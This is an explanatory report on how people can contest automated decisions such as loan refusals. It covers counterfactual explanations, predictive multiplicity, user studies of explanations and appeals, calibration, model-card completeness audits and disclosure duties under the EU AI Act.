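The study's example of a suspicious counterfactual comes from German credit data. The model refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. It seems absurd that asking for more money should help, and two requests this similar should surely get the same answer. So the model is wrong about one of the loans, but the mistake may be approving the larger one rather than refusing the smaller one.

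Suppose, for example, that the only input is a number between 0 and 1 and the true probability of repayment equals that number. For inputs up to 0.5, the model's estimate is twice the input; above that, it falls back towards zero. For someone at 0.2, the model estimates 0.4 and refuses, which is correct. For someone at 0.26, it estimates 0.52 and approves, which is wrong. The person at 0.2 could point to this counterfactual and complain of unequal treatment, but it proves only that the bank should have refused the person at 0.26 too.

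LIME has the same weakness. At an input of 0.6, the model's estimate falls as the input rises, although it should rise. LIME would accurately report this downward slope. The approval is still right, because the model's estimate of 0.8 and the true probability of 0.6 are both above the threshold.

Anchors, the if-then rules that fix a model's result, are not much better. In the German data, one anchor showed that a simple model refused people with low checking-account status who wanted loans of more than 31 months. A loan officer might believe that such people should get these loans if they have good savings. If she is right, the model wrongly refuses people who fit the anchor and have good savings, but this doesn't help an applicant without those savings. If the applicant does have them, a correct anchor would show that the refusal was wrong, but the loan officer's knowledge is what proves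 this, and the anchor adds little.

The German counterfactual also came from an unusually poor model, whose accuracy was 68% when approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time. The applicant's own bank uses a model in which every weight has a sensible direction. None of these methods would reveal anything odd about that model, but the bank would still refuse her because of a stranger's missed payment.

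### Three kinds of stronger evidence

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. In the loan example, each could be enough:

| Evidence | New z | Probability | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The missed payment belongs to someone else | 0.6 | 65% | Approval |
| A second, equally accurate model gives a different answer | 0.075 | 52% | Approval |
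| She missed the payment because she was in hospital, and the bank counts it half | 0.2 | 55% | Approval |

A wrong record is the strongest of the three. Even if the bank defends everything about its model, it has to admit that the model would have approved her given the correct data. But the mistake must be large enough to change the result. If the file had her address wrong and she had lived there for three years, z would rise only to −0.1 and the refusal would stand. She therefore needs to see the data and find out what result the model would give with the corrected version.

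The third kind is a fact for which the model has no input. The bank would have to discount the missed payment by just over a quarter to approve her, so a hospital stay could easily be enough. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, as long as the decision maker uses all of it optimally. Real disputes don't meet that condition, because the bank has no data on how a hospital stay affects the odds of repayment, and applicants mention only the facts that help them. Someone has to judge each case, which is one purpose of the right to a human hearing.

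### When equally good models disagree

The second row of the table comes from this model:

z = 0.5 + 0.7 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 3.5 × debt share of income − 0.8 × missed payments + 0.1 × years at address

For the applicant, the sum is 0.5 + 1.75 − 1.575 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.075. If both models predict past repayments equally well, it is an accident that she applied to a bank using the stricter one. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where equally accurate models give different results for the same person. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) quotes an earlier description of it as a "crisis of justifiability", since the bank has trouble explaining why its model should count for more than the other.

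A single dissenting model is weak evidence, because with enough attempts somebody could probably find one for any borderline applicant. Building many models in the same way and counting their answers is more informative. If 30 out of 100 models approve an applicant, at least 30 are wrong, because the 30 are wrong if she should be refused and the other 70 are wrong if she should be approved. Freiesleben and colleagues use the smaller of the two shares as a minimum for the probability that a model built this way decides her case wrongly.

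That minimum applies to a model picked at random, before anyone knows its answer, whereas the applicant already has a refusal. The minimum is 1% whether 99 of 100 models would approve her or only one would. Her complaint is much stronger if 99 would, so the bank should tell her what share of the models would have approved her. Even a large share wouldn't prove that she would repay. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) stresses that multiplicity concerns whether a prediction could have been different, not whether it was correct.

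Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, call the smaller share the conflict ratio and describe how a provider can calculate it:

1. Find the most accurate model.
2. Train many others on random resamples of the data, with different settings and random seeds.
3. Keep those whose accuracy is close enough to the best.
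4. Run the person's file through all of them and count the answers.

The resampling in the second step was important. In a test on artificial data where half of the cases were coin tosses, training 10,000 models on the same data missed much of the disagreement, while training 200 models on resamples found most of it. But the researchers counted a model as close enough if its accuracy was up to ten percentage points below the best model's, which was about 78%. A bank could fairly object that a model with 68% accuracy is not as good as its own, and a stricter limit would leave less disagreement.

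Frohnapfel and colleagues also argue that the AI Act supports giving deployers a tool for this, because its documentation rules mention performance for "specific persons". But the full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider might reply that figures for groups are enough.

In practice, the disagreement can be fairly limited. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to assess the risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo built 78 alternative models with similar performance but quite different weights, and tested them on people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78. The disagreements were mostly about people near the threshold, so they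 would affect people like the loan applicant, who is at 45% with a threshold of 50%.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk score that any of the models produces, which they call a "built-in appeal". Compared with their ordinary models, this reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders the models missed from 17% to 31%. Overall accuracy improved, partly because most people don't reoffend and partly because the training data lacked recently released people who had stayed out of prison. A bank might not see the same gain, and it would have to pay for the extra defaults. It would probably do better to have staff review the applicants on whom its models disagree.

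### Which failures a counterfactual can reveal

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) are more hopeful about counterfactuals, partly because they only require the information to be good enough to start a review. They also point out that a company may prefer its mistakes to stay hidden, so the company and the person contesting its decision may have different goals. They consider three kinds of failure.

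Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and the employers' software rejected him after a personality test. A counterfactual explanation that he would have got an interview with a better test score would help him contest the rejection as discrimination, but he would also have to show that his condition explained the score and had no bearing on the work. He would need much less supporting evidence if the explanation were that he would have got the interview had he been of another race.

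A counterfactual explanation can help someone contest a prediction based on a pattern that doesn't fit them. In an invented case, a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and he learns that the prediction would be different if he ate meat. Vegans often lack iron, but he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him which assumption to challenge, if he knows enough medicine to recognise it.

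Suppose a bank has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio for a woman. She would notice the mistake if the bank told her that a ratio below some figure would have been enough, and her real ratio was already lower. But the bank might send her a counterfactual about something else. Huang and Grote conclude that it is easier and more reliable to show people their records and ask whether they are correct.

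A counterfactual can show discrimination in a person's own case. If changing only the person's race reverses the decision, the decision depended on race, even if the prediction was accurate. This does not contradict the claim that counterfactuals reveal only errors somewhere nearby, because Freiesleben and colleagues deal with wrong predictions and deliberately set discrimination aside. Changing only race may not reveal discrimination through a postcode or another stand-in for race.

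Discrimination can also take many tests to find. A model might reject a candidate it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only race or only sex would have made no difference. With five protected characteristics and one alternative for each, there are 31 combinations to check. An employer that chooses which counterfactual to send can easily leave out one that shows discrimination.

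### Letting people query the model

Huang and Grote therefore propose that affected people choose the counterfactuals themselves. A person could submit a limited number of altered versions of their own file and see what the model decides. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend similar "what-if" access and say the GDPR arguably already gives people a right to it. Such access goes further than the CJEU's suggestion that a controller may explain how different data would have changed the result, because the applicant would pick the data. Freiesleben and colleagues also claim that the GDPR covers predictive multiplicity, but this is harder to defend because the Court asked for the procedure the controller "actually applied", and the bank didn't apply the other models.

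The loan applicant could use three queries to remove the missed payment, enter a recent raise and test whether living longer at her address would have helped. She might not think of the most useful questions, so Huang and Grote want case workers with legal and statistical knowledge to help people choose them. A case worker handling Behm's application could have suggested testing the personality score.

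One objection is that people could use the answers to copy the model. For the loan model, this would be easy. The applicant already knows her estimate is 45%. If she removes the missed payment and gets 65%, she can convert both figures to log-odds and find that a missed payment lowers the log-odds by about 0.8. Three more queries, one for each of the other inputs, would give her the rest of the formula. If the bank answers only "approve" or "refuse", each query reveals far less. A model with hundreds of inputs would also be much harder to copy, although a competitor could try to combine the answers given to many applicants. Queries can also leak information about the people in the training data, which is another reason to limit their number.

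Gaming is a more serious concern for future applications than for disputes. What the applicant learns from a query can't change the file behind the refusal she is contesting, but she could use it to tailor her next application. Huang and Grote worry that people who are already well off would be best at this. The bank can protect itself by checking payslips and credit records, and by dropping inputs that are easy to fake. When trade secrets are at stake, EU law already lets an authority or a court decide how much the bank has to reveal.

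Running a few extra files through a model costs almost nothing, but case workers and reviews are expensive. Training many alternative models also takes work, particularly if each has to meet the same fairness standards as the original. Some critics would rather have independent bodies test models for safety, as they test medicines, than give everyone a right to an explanation. Huang and Grote reply that this would take away people's own power to object. They leave open how much cost is acceptable. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that an organisation that can't help people contest its decisions perhaps shouldn't automate them.

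Correcting the data costs much less than any of this, and the bank doesn't have to wait for a dispute. Before calculating the applicant's score, it could show her the four inputs on its website and ask her to confirm them. She would see a missed payment to a lender she had never heard of, and could ask the credit bureau to correct the record before the bank refused her.

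## What affected people understand and do with explanations

The bank's letter helps the loan applicant only if she reads it, understands it and does something about the stranger's missed payment. An explanation can make people feel well informed, let them describe the system or predict its decisions, or help them find a real mistake in their own case. Most experiments use invented cases and measure how people feel, so they give little evidence about whether explanations help anyone find a real mistake.

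### What people want to know

In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people with little experience of AI. Half considered an algorithm that Austria's employment agency planned but never used, which would score job-seekers' chances of finding work. The other half considered a wristband that tracks older people's movements and raises an alarm if they fall. The participants were job-seekers, retired people and their relatives, and counsellors and care workers who would use such systems. They questioned a researcher for half an hour and then voted on whether to adopt the system.

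Halfway through, each participant received a list of sample questions collected from AI developers and designers. In total, participants asked 187 questions about how the systems work, 89 about their use in practice, 69 about their purpose and background, and 43 about data. The figure of 187 overstates their interest in the technology, because many of those questions came only after they had seen the list, and some repeated it word for word. But participants asked without prompting which facts about a person the employment algorithm considers. One job-seeker wanted to see the results of any analysis and asked about a right of appeal.

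People's questions may change once a system has accused them of something. To study this, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Each read a fictional letter from their own city warning them about an illegal rental, with a possible fine of up to 21,750 euros in the Amsterdam version. They then received an information sheet about the AI system involved, which the researchers based on one that Amsterdam had designed but not deployed. The sheet used a SHAP-style list to show which features had raised their risk score, such as "Street code +3.87".

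All 21 people most wanted to know why the system had flagged them, and the list of features did not tell them. One asked the city to "tell me the things I have actually missed". A homeowner accused of having no licence can respond by producing it, but has no way to rebut a street code listed as a feature.

Participants who knew little about AI mostly weren't interested in how the system worked, because they didn't see how they could use this in an objection. Those with some technical knowledge asked about the data and possible bias. Only people with experience in AI fairness wanted to challenge the weights or how the city had developed the model. Two thirds of the participants had medium or high AI literacy, and the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts and posters at their own institution, so the general public would probably want even less technical detail.

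### Perceived and actual understanding

Before hearing any explanation, only four of the 24 people in the Austrian study said they did not understand the system well. One retired participant, when asked the reason for rating their understanding highly, mentioned late-night television programmes about AI. After half an hour of questions and answers, four people rated their understanding higher and six rated it lower. Nine became more confident about their vote.

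A lower rating of one's own understanding can be a sign of learning. One job-seeker said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." Schmude and colleagues cite earlier work in which people's understanding improved while their own estimate of it fell. Schmude and colleagues did not test what their participants knew, so the ratings can't show who had learned something and who had only become more confident.

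Experiments that did test understanding have had mixed results, according to the same paper. In one, interactive explanations helped people understand an algorithm for student admissions, but when other researchers tried them for car insurance, they reduced understanding. In another experiment, lay users preferred a chart to a text but had trouble reading it correctly. SHAP explanations did not improve people's understanding of an automated financial adviser. A bank therefore can't assume that a format will work in its letters just because it worked elsewhere or customers like it.

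*Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) asked people which of two pieces of feedback on an invented loan application was more useful to the customer. In one example, the shorter version tells Cora, aged 57, that the bank would have refused her even if she had asked for $1,397 instead of $14,318. The longer version adds that this is because of her age. The paper reports that people prefer the longer kind. The added reason could matter a great deal to Cora, who might want to know whether the bank may use her age like this. But the participants' preference doesn't show that she would notice the problem or complain about it.

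Choosing the explanations that satisfy people most could even hide mistakes. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people's satisfaction with counterfactuals depended mainly on whether they found the suggested change feasible and trusted the explanation. A bank that gave only the most satisfying counterfactual would probably tell the loan applicant about her debts, which she can change, and leave out the missed payment.

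### Whether empty explanations satisfy people

Suppose the bank wrote only that it refused the loan "because your application did not meet our lending criteria". This has the form of a reason but gives the applicant no useful information. Psychologists call such explanations placebic. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) recounts Langer and colleagues' original finding that people notice when an explanation is missing but may accept an empty one if the inconvenience is small. They look at the content more carefully when they have a reason to.

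*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes an experiment in which people practised puzzles with an automated agent. Some received actionable explanations, some received placebic (uninformative) ones and some received none. People with actionable explanations and people with placebic ones did not differ significantly in satisfaction, and they gave similar ratings of how well the agent explained things. But those with actionable explanations got significantly higher puzzle scores, a benefit that a satisfaction survey alone would have missed.

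The study doesn't establish that people are equally satisfied with any coherent explanation in their own language, as the researchers conclude, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The survey may have been poor at detecting differences, since placebic explanations, which give no real information, were also not significantly more satisfying than no explanation. The participants were playing a puzzle, so they had little at stake. Langer's research suggests that someone who has just been refused a loan would read the letter explaining the decision more critically.

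This experiment did not test misleading explanations, which may be harder to resist than empty ones. The applicant could easily see that "lending criteria" explains nothing, but she would find it harder to notice that a true reason was misleading, such as one that mentioned only her time at her address.

### Whether people judge the decision fair

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) ran the most detailed experiment on loans, reported in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. They told 267 people online about Kim, an invented person whose loan application a bank had refused. Everyone saw the ten kinds of information the bank had requested, such as income and credit score. About half also learned how much weight each item had and what changes would have led to approval.

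The researchers randomly varied three other parts of the story. The loan was for a house or a holiday. The process was fully automated, or an employee checked cases in which the algorithm had low confidence. Kim had no right to appeal, the right to object and add information, or the right to ask a different person for a new decision.

In a later experiment, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 223 people about a city that uses AI to detect illegal holiday rentals (*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, 2025). In some versions the process was fully automated, and in others an official evaluated the AI's output and made the final decision. Participants rated the decision-maker's ability, benevolence and integrity.

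The effect sizes in the table are, roughly, the share of the variation in people's ratings that goes with each difference between the stories.

| Experiment | Difference between the stories | What people rated | Effect size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan | Explanation, or only the list of data | Fairness of the information | 0.22 |
| Loan | Right to appeal, or none | Fairness of the procedure | 0.14 |
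| Loan | Employee checks uncertain cases, or full automation | Fairness of the procedure | Below 0.01 |
| Rental | Official makes the final decision, or full automation | Ability | 0.32 |
| Rental | Official makes the final decision, or full automation | Integrity | 0.24 |
| Rental | Official makes the final decision, or full automation | Benevolence | 0.18 |

The 0.22 is large, corresponding to a gap of about one standard deviation between people who saw the explanation and people who didn't. Both kinds of appeal made the procedure seem fairer, with no significant difference between them. But some participants whose story included an appeal still gave low ratings for how much say Kim had.

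Ratings of overall fairness were more closely tied to ratings of the procedure than to ratings of the information. Each extra point for the procedure went with 0.87 more points for overall fairness, compared with 0.27 for the information. These figures are a reason to doubt that a letter alone will make a refusal seem fair. They don't prove that a better procedure would have three times the effect of a better letter, because the same people gave all the ratings within a few minutes.

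Human involvement made no detectable difference in the loan experiment but a large one in the rental experiment. Yurrita and colleagues suggest this is partly because the bank employee only supervised the algorithm, while the city official decided the outcome. The experiments also differed in settings and questions. Even when an official made the decision, people rated the city's benevolence at −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for full automation.

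Participants in both experiments rated descriptions and never saw an employee or official at work, so a bank might gain as much approval by promising a careful reviewer as by having one. The loan study also asked participants about Kim rather than themselves, because people tend to find decisions fair when they benefit from them. This reduces that bias but tells us less about how a refused applicant would feel.

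### From a refusal to an appeal

Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, studied people who had actually been refused something, although no algorithm was involved in the decisions. They interviewed six people in the Boston area who had applied for housing assistance and 20 villagers near Chennai, India, who were seeking land deeds. They also interviewed 18 case managers, lawyers, officials and others involved in such cases.

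One woman in Boston appealed after the housing authority denied her priority status, and she won. She said afterwards that she still did not understand the reason for the denial, but her case manager had understood it and guided her through the appeal. So an explanation can help someone who never understands it, as long as it reaches someone on their side who does. Without that help, the woman might well have given up. She had moved to the United States from El Salvador, did not want to "stir up trouble", and said she wouldn't appeal again.

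Some people never get to read an explanation. Boston applicants generally had ten days to respond to the housing authority, and those who missed a letter could lose their place on a waiting list. One woman had followed up on her application for about a decade when she discovered that her name was no longer on the list. The authority sent its letters by certified mail, but few people replied to warnings that they might be denied, and a senior official wondered whether the warnings had reached them. One employee waited a few extra days before sending a denial to a homeless shelter. She also added a machine translation if she happened to know that the applicant didn't speak English.

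People who do respond may not know what to say. A lawyer said that tenants with disabilities often have a good legal argument but don't know the term "reasonable accommodation". The agency isn't supposed to insist on those words, but it may fail to help someone who doesn't use them. A tenant without a lawyer might just apologise and promise that the problem won't happen again, while a lawyer would say that the tenant is in treatment and explain what will change. A case manager added that clients with cognitive impairments sometimes misunderstand a question at a hearing and answer "no" when they need to say "yes".

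In the Indian villages, several women felt they could not speak "well or courageously" to officials because they had not studied. Local coordinators went to meetings with them and had officials sign and date copies of their applications, because officials sometimes claimed never to have received the applications. Officials repeatedly refused a widow's card to one woman whose husband had disappeared, because she had no death certificate. The reason was clear, but she could do nothing about it. She and others in the same position got their cards after they went to the district office as a group and attracted media attention.

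Some homeowners in the rental interviews also thought people would need to act together to challenge an AI system. A Boston lawyer was already trying this against a tenant-screening algorithm, working with housing organisations to find people it had turned down.

Karusala and colleagues did not count how many people appealed or won. They also found many participants through lawyers, case managers and a local charity, so they probably heard from too few people who had no help. There is even less evidence on access requests, and the cases of CK and the Finnish borrower can't show what people usually receive.

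Organisations may worry that better explanations will bring too many complaints. One interviewee in *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), a study of how to regulate public-sector AI, expected institutions that did this properly to be "submerged by requests and contestation". The Boston housing authority instead received too few complaints. A clearer letter would probably bring more appeals, but some would correct mistakes that the organisation would otherwise never hear about.

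### A better first page

The homeowners who read the invented warning wanted a short, concrete reason first and the details at the end. They also wanted to talk to someone who would listen, and many asked for an independent person to help them. Yurrita and colleagues report these requests but did not test letters that met them. In the pilot for the loan experiment, 43% of 58 participants preferred a combination of weights and counterfactuals, and none of the four other kinds of explanation got more than 16%. This result also shows only what people preferred, and the homeowners' reaction to "Street code +3.87" suggests that the counterfactuals may be the more useful part of the combination.

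The bank could use these findings by putting a new first page in front of its letter:

> We refused your loan. Your credit record shows a missed payment to [lender] on [date]. Without it, we would have approved the loan. Is this payment yours? If it isn't, or if you missed it because of something like an illness, please call [name] on [number]. You don't need any documents or legal terms to start. A friend or adviser can call for you, and we can arrange an interpreter. The next page lists all the information we used and other changes that would have led to approval. The last page shows the calculation.

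If she did miss the payment, the advice about her debts on the next page will be more useful. The offer of an interpreter should also appear in the languages the bank's customers commonly speak, since someone who can't read the letter won't find the offer.

The bank should test whether the page helps people find errors. It could give volunteers letters about their own finances, each containing one false entry, and count how many notice it and call the number. If 40% did so with the old letter and 55% with the new one, the bank would need about 170 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The volunteers should include people who read slowly, use a screen reader or speak another language. Afterwards, the bank can record how many refused applicants call and how many of those calls change the decision. Few calls could mean that the bank's records are accurate or that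 people aren't reading the letters, so it should also phone a random sample of those who didn't call and check their data with them.

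## How a system's limitations are measured and disclosed

Phoning refused applicants can uncover errors in their records, but it won't show the bank that its model predicts poorly for the self-employed. Someone has to measure that fault across many borrowers and report it to the people who rely on the model. Audits show that the documents meant to report such faults often leave out the most useful figures, and the evidence that people act on the warnings they do get is mixed.

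### What 92% accuracy can hide

Suppose the software company tests the loan model on 10,000 past borrowers whose records it did not use to fit the weights. The model makes the right decision in 92% of cases. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Salaried | Self-employed | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borrowers | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Borrowers who repaid | 8,100 | 800 | 8,900 |
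| Repaid, but the model would have refused them | 243 | 200 | 443 |
| Defaulted, but the model would have approved them | 297 | 60 | 357 |
| Accuracy | 94% | 74% | 92% |
| Wrongful refusals, as a share of those who repaid | 3% | 25% | 5% |
| Wrongful approvals, as a share of those who defaulted | 33% | 30% | 32% |

The model would refuse a quarter of the self-employed people who repay, compared with 3% of the salaried people who do. This difference has little effect on the model's overall accuracy because only a tenth of the borrowers are self-employed. The overall accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, since a bank that approved everybody would have been right 89% of the time.

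The two types of error need separate figures because they mostly hurt different people. A wrongful refusal denies the applicant a loan, while a wrongful approval costs the bank money and can leave the borrower with a debt she can't pay. Both error rates also depend on the threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 would reduce wrongful refusals and increase wrongful approvals, so a provider that leaves the threshold to the bank should report the rates for several thresholds.

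Even this table has a gap. As in any test on old loans, the people whom lenders refused are missing.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities come true as often as they should, so that 70% of the people with an estimate of 70% repay. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, describe the usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts borrowers into bins by their estimates, finds the gap in each bin between the average estimate and the share who repaid, and averages the gaps:

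ECE = Σ (borrowers in the bin / all borrowers) × |share who repaid − average estimate|

For example, suppose the average estimate for half of the borrowers is 90%, and 87% of them repay. The average estimate for the other half is 60%, and 67% of them repay. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.05.

Poor calibration is often easy to correct after training. Nizri and colleagues trained a neural network on about 255,000 loan records, then adjusted its estimates with isotonic regression, a method that moves estimates closer to the observed rates without reversing the order of any two. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.064 to 0.006, and accuracy stayed at about 81%.

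A model can be calibrated overall but wrong for a particular group. Suppose it estimates that each of 1,000 loan applicants has a 70% chance of repaying, and 700 repay. If 612 of the 900 salaried applicants (68%) and 88 of the 100 self-employed applicants (88%) repay, the estimate is slightly too high for the first group and much too low for the second.

The accuracy table contains a sign of the same fault. The model would have refused 340 self-employed borrowers, of whom 200 repaid and 140 defaulted. It refuses only people whose estimated chance of repaying is 50% or less, so if its estimates were accurate, no more than about half of these borrowers would have repaid, but 59% did.

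A model can be well calibrated without being useful. If 89% of borrowers repay, a model that gives every borrower an 89% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated but can't tell any of them apart. And if two groups repay at different rates, their wrongful refusal rates will usually differ even when the estimates are calibrated within each group. A provider therefore has to report both calibration and error rates.

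### A poor statement and a better one

The company could describe its test to the bank like this:

> Our model is 92% accurate. Like all statistical tools, it can make mistakes, and customers should always use their own judgement.

Both sentences are true, but the bank can't do anything with them. With the same invented results, the company could write:

> In March 2026, we tested version 2.1 on 10,000 loans that two lenders made in 2022 and that we had not used to build the model. With a threshold of 50%, the model made the right decision in 92% of cases. Approving everyone would have been right in 89%. The model refused 3% of the salaried borrowers who repaid and 25% of the self-employed borrowers who repaid (likely range: 22% to 28%). Its estimates for self-employed people are too low. Of those given about a 70% chance of repaying, 88% repaid. The model is therefore not suitable for refusing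 self-employed applicants. If the address field is empty, the model counts it as zero years at the address, which can lower an estimate from 60% to 45% for someone who has lived there for six years. We do not know how often the model is wrong for people whom both lenders refused, for joint applications, for loans above 30,000 euros or in a recession, because we have not tested it in these cases. The attached table gives the error rates for other thresholds. We will repeat the test every year and send you the results.

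The bank can now send self-employed applicants to its staff and make the address field compulsory. The company could easily leave out the paragraph on what it didn't test, because it has no results to report there. Without that paragraph, the bank can't tell whether the system passed the test on joint applications or was never tested on them.

### From model cards to instructions for use

Researchers proposed standard formats for this information in the late 2010s. A datasheet describes a dataset, including where the data came from and what it is suitable for. A model card does the same for a model, with sections on training, evaluation, uses and limitations. The inspiration for model cards came from food labels and the datasheets of the electronics industry, according to Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*

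AI companies now also publish system cards, which cover a model together with the safeguards around it. Free Systems' *Model Cards* lists the one for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words, while the average model card in Liang and colleagues' study had 191. However long the card is, a bank that builds a lending tool on a general model has to test for itself how often the tool wrongly refuses loans, because this depends on the bank's own prompt and applicants.

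Model cards are voluntary, whereas Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions for use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, these must be "concise, complete, correct and clear" and contain at least:

- the provider's identity and contact details, and those of any authorised representative
- the intended purpose
- the tested and expected level of accuracy, with the measures used, as well as robustness and cybersecurity, and anything known or foreseeable that could affect them
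- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
- where applicable, what the system can provide to help explain its output
- when appropriate, its performance for the specific people or groups it is meant for
- when appropriate, specifications for the input data, or other relevant information about the training, validation and test data
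- where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately
- any changes to the system that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment
- the human oversight measures
- the computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance needed
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the system's logs

This list covers most of the better statement, but it doesn't mention calibration, the date of the test or what the provider didn't test. Providers must give group results only "when appropriate". A provider might argue that its 92% figure states a level of accuracy and the measure used, and that nothing more is appropriate. The bank could answer that a 25% wrongful refusal rate is a limitation of performance, which the article also covers, and that instructions without it are incomplete. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article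 13*, the article applies to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. It applies to credit scoring from December 2027, like the Act's other duties for listed systems. Until then, a bank that wants these figures should ask for them in its contract.

The instructions go to the deployer, and Article 13 gives the applicant no right to see them. The transparency duties in Article 50, which have applied since August 2026, require disclosure to individuals, but the European Commission says they concern such things as chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition.

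| Fact | What the bank gets from the provider | What the applicant gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall accuracy | Yes, under Article 13 | No explicit right |
| Error rates for groups | "When appropriate", under Article 13 | No explicit right |
| Conditions that reduce accuracy | Yes, under Article 13 | Possibly, as a "risk" under the credit directive |
| Her own data and how it affected the result | The bank already holds the data | Yes, on request |
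| That the bank's chatbot is an AI system | Not relevant | Yes, under Article 50 |

A bank can know that its system wrongly refuses a quarter of creditworthy self-employed people and still legally send one of them a refusal letter that discusses only her debts. She can argue that the credit directive's duty to explain risks entitles her to more information. One sentence in the letter would be enough: "In tests, this system refused 25 out of 100 self-employed people who went on to repay."

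### How complete the documents are

Liang and colleagues examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as of October 2022. Fewer than half had a model card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers searched the 32,111 cards for keywords to see which sections developers had filled in.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
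| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

Developers were much more likely to describe how they built a model than where it fails. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included disclaimers, such as a statement that the model was not for production use. The evaluation sections tended to give results for the whole test set, which can hide gaps like the one in the loan example.

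Later audits suggest that little has changed. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) rated 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90% included evaluation metrics, while limitations, bias and safety tests were often mentioned but rarely described in detail. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) scored 97,940 automatically generated inventories of what Hugging Face models contain. On average, the inventories included only 19.5% of the model-card information. The three samples differ too much to show a trend, and automated scoring can show only that a field is filled in.

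The largest AI companies also disclose less than they could. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of general-purpose models on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney each got 14. The average was just under 41, down from 58 the year before. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, because Stanford HAI notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria. But some companies did stop publishing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

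Companies scored higher for disclosing test results than for most other topics in the index, but often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test data. Customers need to know this because a model trained on the test questions will do better on the test than at work.

Even in medicine, where a regulator reviews products before they go on sale, public summaries often omit details of testing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers the summaries for 691 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by July 2023. Sample sizes were missing for 53% of devices, and demographic details for 95.5%. Only 8.7% had results for separate groups, such as men and women. That share rose from 2.5% among devices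 cleared before 2021 to 19.3% among those cleared from 2021 onwards, but the share with safety test results fell from 37% to 13%.

Reporting on newer devices still has large gaps. Fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 came with complete figures for both sensitivity (the share of sick people the device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears), according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. A manufacturer may have measured a missing figure and given it only to the regulator, but a hospital that relies on the public summary can't use it.

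The evidence may also not exist. HealthDay reported in August 2026 that Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues at the University of Toronto could link only 2.5% of 1,357 cleared devices to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time.

Deployers could fill some of these gaps with their own tests, but many don't. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a survey in which hospitals used models from their records-software supplier, but only 44% checked for bias locally.

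### Whether warnings make people more careful

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* compared different warnings directly. In this experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered questions, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The advice was wrong about half the time. Some participants got a general disclaimer telling them to verify the information. Others saw highlighting on words that the model had been unsure about. These are the results for logic questions from a law school entrance test, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

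| Version | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 66% | 44% |
| General disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 62% |

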